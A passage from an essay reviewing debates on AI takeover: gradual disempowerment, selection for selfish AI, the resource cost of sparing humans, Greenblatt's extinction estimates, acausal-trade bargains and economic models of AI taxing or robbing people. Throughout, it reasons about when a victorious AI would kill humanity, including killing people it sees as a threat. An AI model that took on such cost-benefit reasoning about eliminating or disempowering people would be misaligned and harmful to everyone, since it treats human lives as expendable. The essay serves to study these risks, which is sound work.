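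Critch's post also includes a much faster story. Two countries set their AI systems to answer any attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies, and one system malfunctions. The resulting war kills everyone, although neither country wanted it. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand such a decision completely and irreversibly to a system so bad at foreseeing the result.

### Selection for selfish AI

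Competition might also change what AI systems are like. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, that future AI systems will probably be selfish too, and that this may lead to human extinction. Selection doesn't require anyone to want this outcome. If AI systems differ, and companies copy the ones that gain the most money or influence, later systems will resemble the ones that were copied.

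This leads to human deaths only if selection works against AIs that are kind to humans. An AI that uses some of its resources to keep people alive has less left for growth than one that uses none. If the difference matters enough, the kinder systems become rare, and eventually nobody with any power is willing to support humans.

The main difficulty is that this might happen very slowly. Christiano raised this objection to Critch, who relies on a similar mechanism. Christiano estimated that if the average investor saves 99% of their income and you save only 95%, your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the fall is only about 30%. Either way, you would be thousands of times richer. Critch replied that the danger comes early, when a country that ignores human values might gain enough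 advantage to threaten its rivals, which would then copy it. That is more plausible than slow selection over centuries, but it makes the argument depend on war or the threat of it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system were selfish and each one followed its instructions. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve people largely because they depend on people.

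Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. Wages might rise at first as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil money already depend less on their citizens, and a state that got its revenue from AI companies and used automated police would likewise have less reason to listen to its citizens.

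Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that kills its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves, one hostile to humans could last much longer and do far more damage.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. AI companies might outbid people for land and energy, so that food became unaffordable even as the economy grew. Supply chains that serve people might also disappear because other customers paid more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, in which people lose their jobs through widespread use of AI and then can't afford to survive.

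Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and giving people the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. They also doubt that owning capital would be enough to protect people, citing the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But those aristocrats didn't starve, so their example supports relative disempowerment much better than it supports mass death. A government with a rapidly growing economy could feed everyone with a shrinking share of its budget, so its citizens would die only if it became hostile or completely indifferent to them.

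*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption matters most when people begin to go hungry. Until machines can run everything, some workers can still strike, and some soldiers and police officers still have families who need to eat. Displacement therefore probably couldn't kill most people until the machine economy could sustain itself, which is also when an AI could first kill everyone deliberately and still keep running.

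Even then, unaffordable food wouldn't kill everyone. People who grow their own crops on land that nobody else wants don't need an income to eat. They would die only if AI systems took that land or ruined the air, water or climate, as in Critch's story. Displacement would explain why people could no longer prevent this, but the last deaths would be a by-product of industry.

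## Would an AI that had won let humans live?

If industry would otherwise kill the last people, an AI in full control of it could choose to leave them enough to live on. Whether it would do so depends on how much it would have to give up and whether it has any reason to give that up.

### What sparing people would cost

An AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would have to leave a gap for the Earth. The Earth has a radius *R* of about 6,400 km and orbits at a distance *d* of about 150 million km, so the share of the Sun's light that reaches it is

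πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same ratio on their book's website, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, although the percentage beside it is a hundred times too high. They add that the gap would take some engineering. Solar collectors closer to the Sun naturally orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap wouldn't stay in line with the planet by itself. The collectors' waste heat would also cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

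Keeping people alive without natural sunlight could take much less energy than letting sunlight reach Earth. All human bodies together use 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output.

The larger loss would probably come from delay. An AI that held back its industry to keep the Earth habitable would send out its probes later, and some galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He put the total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by Toby Ord that gives a similar answer. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one five-billionth of the reachable universe,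 so a month would lose about one part in 60 billion.

### Whether it would pay

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because it would be giving up so little. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Several readers objected that Arnault gives money to charity, but he chooses the causes, and Yudkowsky's point is that the size of a fortune makes very little difference unless its owner wants the thing in question. Even if Arnault spent $77 each on things picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that.

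Christiano agrees that an AI with no interest in humans might kill them for a tiny gain. But because the gain is so small, he thinks even a very slight preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would happily spend more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. He could understand someone putting the chance of that at 50%, but not at 10%.

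A lot depends on what "a little" means. One reader of Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths imagined an AI that values each human life at 1 unit and each star it can use at 1,000. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to save humanity, because eight billion people would be worth eight million stars to it. But by Ord's figures, a year's delay would lose it three galaxies, or about 300 billion stars, so it would wait only about 14 minutes. An AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it had to keep people alive would wait five years.

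Humans often set aside a small share of their budget for things that matter little to them, and they set aside more as they get richer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to compare all the possible uses of its resources, so it would give humans their 800 gigawatts only if it had no better use for the power. Nobody knows which way of allocating resources an AI would learn in training. Christiano's evidence comes mostly from humans, but it does at least concern existing minds.

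Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI's slight care for humans would protect them once combined with its other goals. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they point out that even people who want to preserve nature might edit out the parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. Or it might grant people's wishes without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. Soares told Christiano that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but that he would still count people as killed if the AI replaced them with improved copies.

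This argument works better against a good future for humans than against human survival. Several of their examples leave people alive in a world they would hate, and an AI would have to care about people in a much more exact way to make them flourish than to let them live. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares humans to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them took very little effort and carried no risk, even if they had no idea what a good life for an octopus was and didn't intend to give them half the planet.

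### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes, turned these considerations into numbers, while warning that the notes were low-effort and the topic very speculative. He thinks there is an 85% chance that an AI that has taken over would have at least some slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that the motive exists and suffices is therefore

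0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

or about 70%. He then adjusts this upwards a little, partly because he sees a 30% chance that the AI would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on human survival. It also might not want rapid industrial growth at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

To this he adds the 4% chance of extinction from an AI that actively wants people dead or altered. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself does. The sum is about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of humanity that dies is

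0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

or about half. All of this assumes that an AI takeover has happened.

The result depends far more on the 85% than on any other number here. The reader who compared lives with stars accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a slight motive to spare people. If you put 12% into the first calculation instead of 85%, the chance that a motive exists and suffices drops to about 10%, and industry kills most people in roughly nine takeovers out of ten. With Christiano's lower limit of 50%, that chance is 40%. People who expect near-certain extinction and people who expect many survivors therefore disagree mostly about how likely an AI is to have this motive.

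### When slight care isn't enough

A slight motive to keep humans alive is much less likely to protect them if the AI sees them as a threat than if they are merely in its way. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, but humans have a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking everything from it. Killing them would then save it an expected thousandth of its resources, a million times more than it would give up for their survival. The two amounts become comparable once the humans' chance falls to about one in a billion, but the AI may have killed them by then.

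Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill almost nobody, most people, or any number in between. He expects more deaths if the AI is weak, because it would have fewer ways to be confident of winning without killing people. But an AI that needs human allies for a while might benefit from killing fewer.

An AI that cares slightly about humans might still let its industry kill them if it is very impatient or is racing rivals that won't stop for people. If a month's delay would make it lose more than a millionth of everything it values, and sparing humans is worth only a billionth, it won't wait. Greenblatt adds that the AI might simply never get round to sparing them. People and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take little effort. He suspects an AI running a huge industrial expansion would be better placed to act on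 them, but he isn't sure.

### Shelters and uploaded minds

An AI with a slight motive to keep humans alive might also look for the option that uses the fewest resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Moving people into shelters while the oceans boiled would take less. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, would take the least, perhaps around a trillionth.

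An AI that cared about each person would have to build shelters for all eight billion, but one that only wanted the species to continue would need room for just a few thousand. Nearly everyone could therefore die without humanity going extinct. A reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* pointed out that air and food are free now, but would become expensive products if someone were taking the planet apart. An AI willing to spend a dollar on a person's survival might not be willing to pay for their place in a shelter.

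Whether a person survives being uploaded is partly a philosophical question. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. In its author's comments, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests an even less generous option, in which the AI lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Most people would count that as extinction, but the AI might not, because humans would exist again later.

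### Payment from other worlds

Greenblatt's 85% includes the chance that someone else would give the AI something in return for sparing humans. This could be an alien civilisation that the AI expects to meet, or a civilisation that it will never meet but could deal with through acausal trade. In acausal trade, parties that cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other would do.

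Matolcsi describes a concrete version, based on an idea he traces to a 2007 mailing-list post by Rolf Nelson. In it, humans somewhere build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and come to control a large part of the universe. They use a little of it to run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, realistic enough that a newly victorious AI can't tell it is in one. If an AI that takes over inside a simulation leaves the simulated humans alone and binds itself to do so for at least a billion years, the real humans give it ten real planets. If it harms the simulated humans, or first tries to find out whether its world is real, it gets at most a server to run on.

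Now suppose an AI takes over in our world. It doesn't know whether the world is real or one of these simulations. If *p* is the probability that it is in a simulation, sparing the Earth gains it 10 planets with probability *p* and costs it one planet with probability 1 − *p*. An AI that simply wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare the Earth if

10p > 1 − p

which means if *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The real cost may be the delay to its expansion, which is much more than one planet, but Matolcsi thinks the successful humans could afford to raise their offer to match.

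The successful humans in this story live in other branches of reality, where chance events at the quantum level turned out differently, and Soares objected that there may be hardly any such branches. Being 20% confident that humanity will succeed doesn't mean thinking that 20% of branches succeed, because the outcome may already be settled without our knowing which way. If success needed 75 more coin flips to land the right way, only one branch in about 38 billion trillion would make it. Soares calculated that those survivors couldn't buy even one star for everyone who lost, if they spent all they had.

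Soares also doubts that they would spend it on us. They would have many other doomed populations to consider, AIs in other branches might be making competing offers, and they might value one large flourishing civilisation more than two small ones. Matolcsi answers that a small minority who disagreed would be enough, and that he would be one of them. He also finds the 75 coin flips implausible, because the world is chaotic enough for wars, illnesses and chance meetings to change how AI development goes. If nothing that happened over several years could shift the odds by more than that, he argues, it is hard to see why Soares works on AI safety.

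The two later discussed the proposal in private, and Soares withdrew his argument that the successful humans couldn't work out which AIs to reward. He now accepts that the chance of someone sparing humans under such a bargain isn't vanishingly small. He still finds it simpler to imagine the AI selling humans to aliens, who might have strange plans for them, and expects most people to experience nothing further.

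The number of simulations may not matter either. An AI that cares about all of reality, not just what happens to the copy of itself making the decision, would consider only how much the successful humans could offer in total. Matolcsi agrees, but thinks the first AI to take over might not reason so consistently. Another commenter noted that people today can't bind their descendants to keep the promise.

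I'm reluctant to put a number on any of this because it depends on how an unknown mind would reason about worlds it can't observe.

Even if the bargain works, it protects people least when they threaten the AI. Matolcsi says an AI that believed in the ten planets probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would still bomb the United States if that improved its chance of taking over the world.

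### Law, trade and taxation

A more ordinary hope is that AI systems would leave people alone because both need the same laws. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that good laws matter more than shared values. His *Chalmers Reply #2* responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was AI systems that would provably always have benign values and pass them on to their successors. Hanson thinks it would be much easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties.

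*The case for AI property rights* explains why powerful AI systems might want to keep property laws. Alaska's private and state wealth is about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. They don't, partly because everyone would then wonder who was next. If a group of AI systems robbed humans, each system would likewise wonder whether it was next. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the law should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They think that without those rights, humans and AI systems would each do best by destroying or disempowering the other first. The rights would make small, repeated deals possible, giving both sides something to lose from conflict.

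Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AI systems could respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as people don't conclude that a farmer is a thief when they see him take eggs from a hen. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, so they wouldn't need to judge each other by how they treated humans. Alaskans are a poor model for humans because they are the same kind of creature as other Americans and vote in the same elections. The legal argument seems strongest while AI systems still hold their wealth through human courts and banks and can't yet verify each other's intentions.

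Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would happen if humans had no legal protection at all. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants something that people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. If people can flee to a rival AI, the local one has a reason to take less. If they can't, it can still do better by taxing them than by robbing them. Suppose it gets *S* by taking everything once and only *s* in each later period, because people then have little reason to produce more. Taxing brings in *T* every period. If δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period relative to this one, it prefers to tax when

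δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1, that requires δ to be at least two-thirds. Thompson argues that even an AI that would deal with people only once might pay them in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. He therefore warns against deliberately building short-sighted AI, which some safety researchers have proposed to stop AI from seeking power.

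In the model, an AI has a reason to keep people only if their work is worth more to it than whatever could replace them. Thompson thinks it would be, because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Working alone, one needs 26 hours to make 30 of each and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. He objects that this arithmetic assumes both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay, and many were sent to the glue factory.

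Thompson's inequality shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the AI can clear people off their land and run machines there that bring in *R* each period, so that its income after the robbery is *R* instead of *s*. If *R* is greater than *T*, the left side is always smaller than the right, and no amount of patience makes the AI prefer to tax. A patient AI would have more reason to replace people, because it would value all the later periods in which the machines did better. Thompson does consider an AI that needs nothing from humans, and suggests that they could pay it to limit its pollution, but they would have to find something to pay it with.
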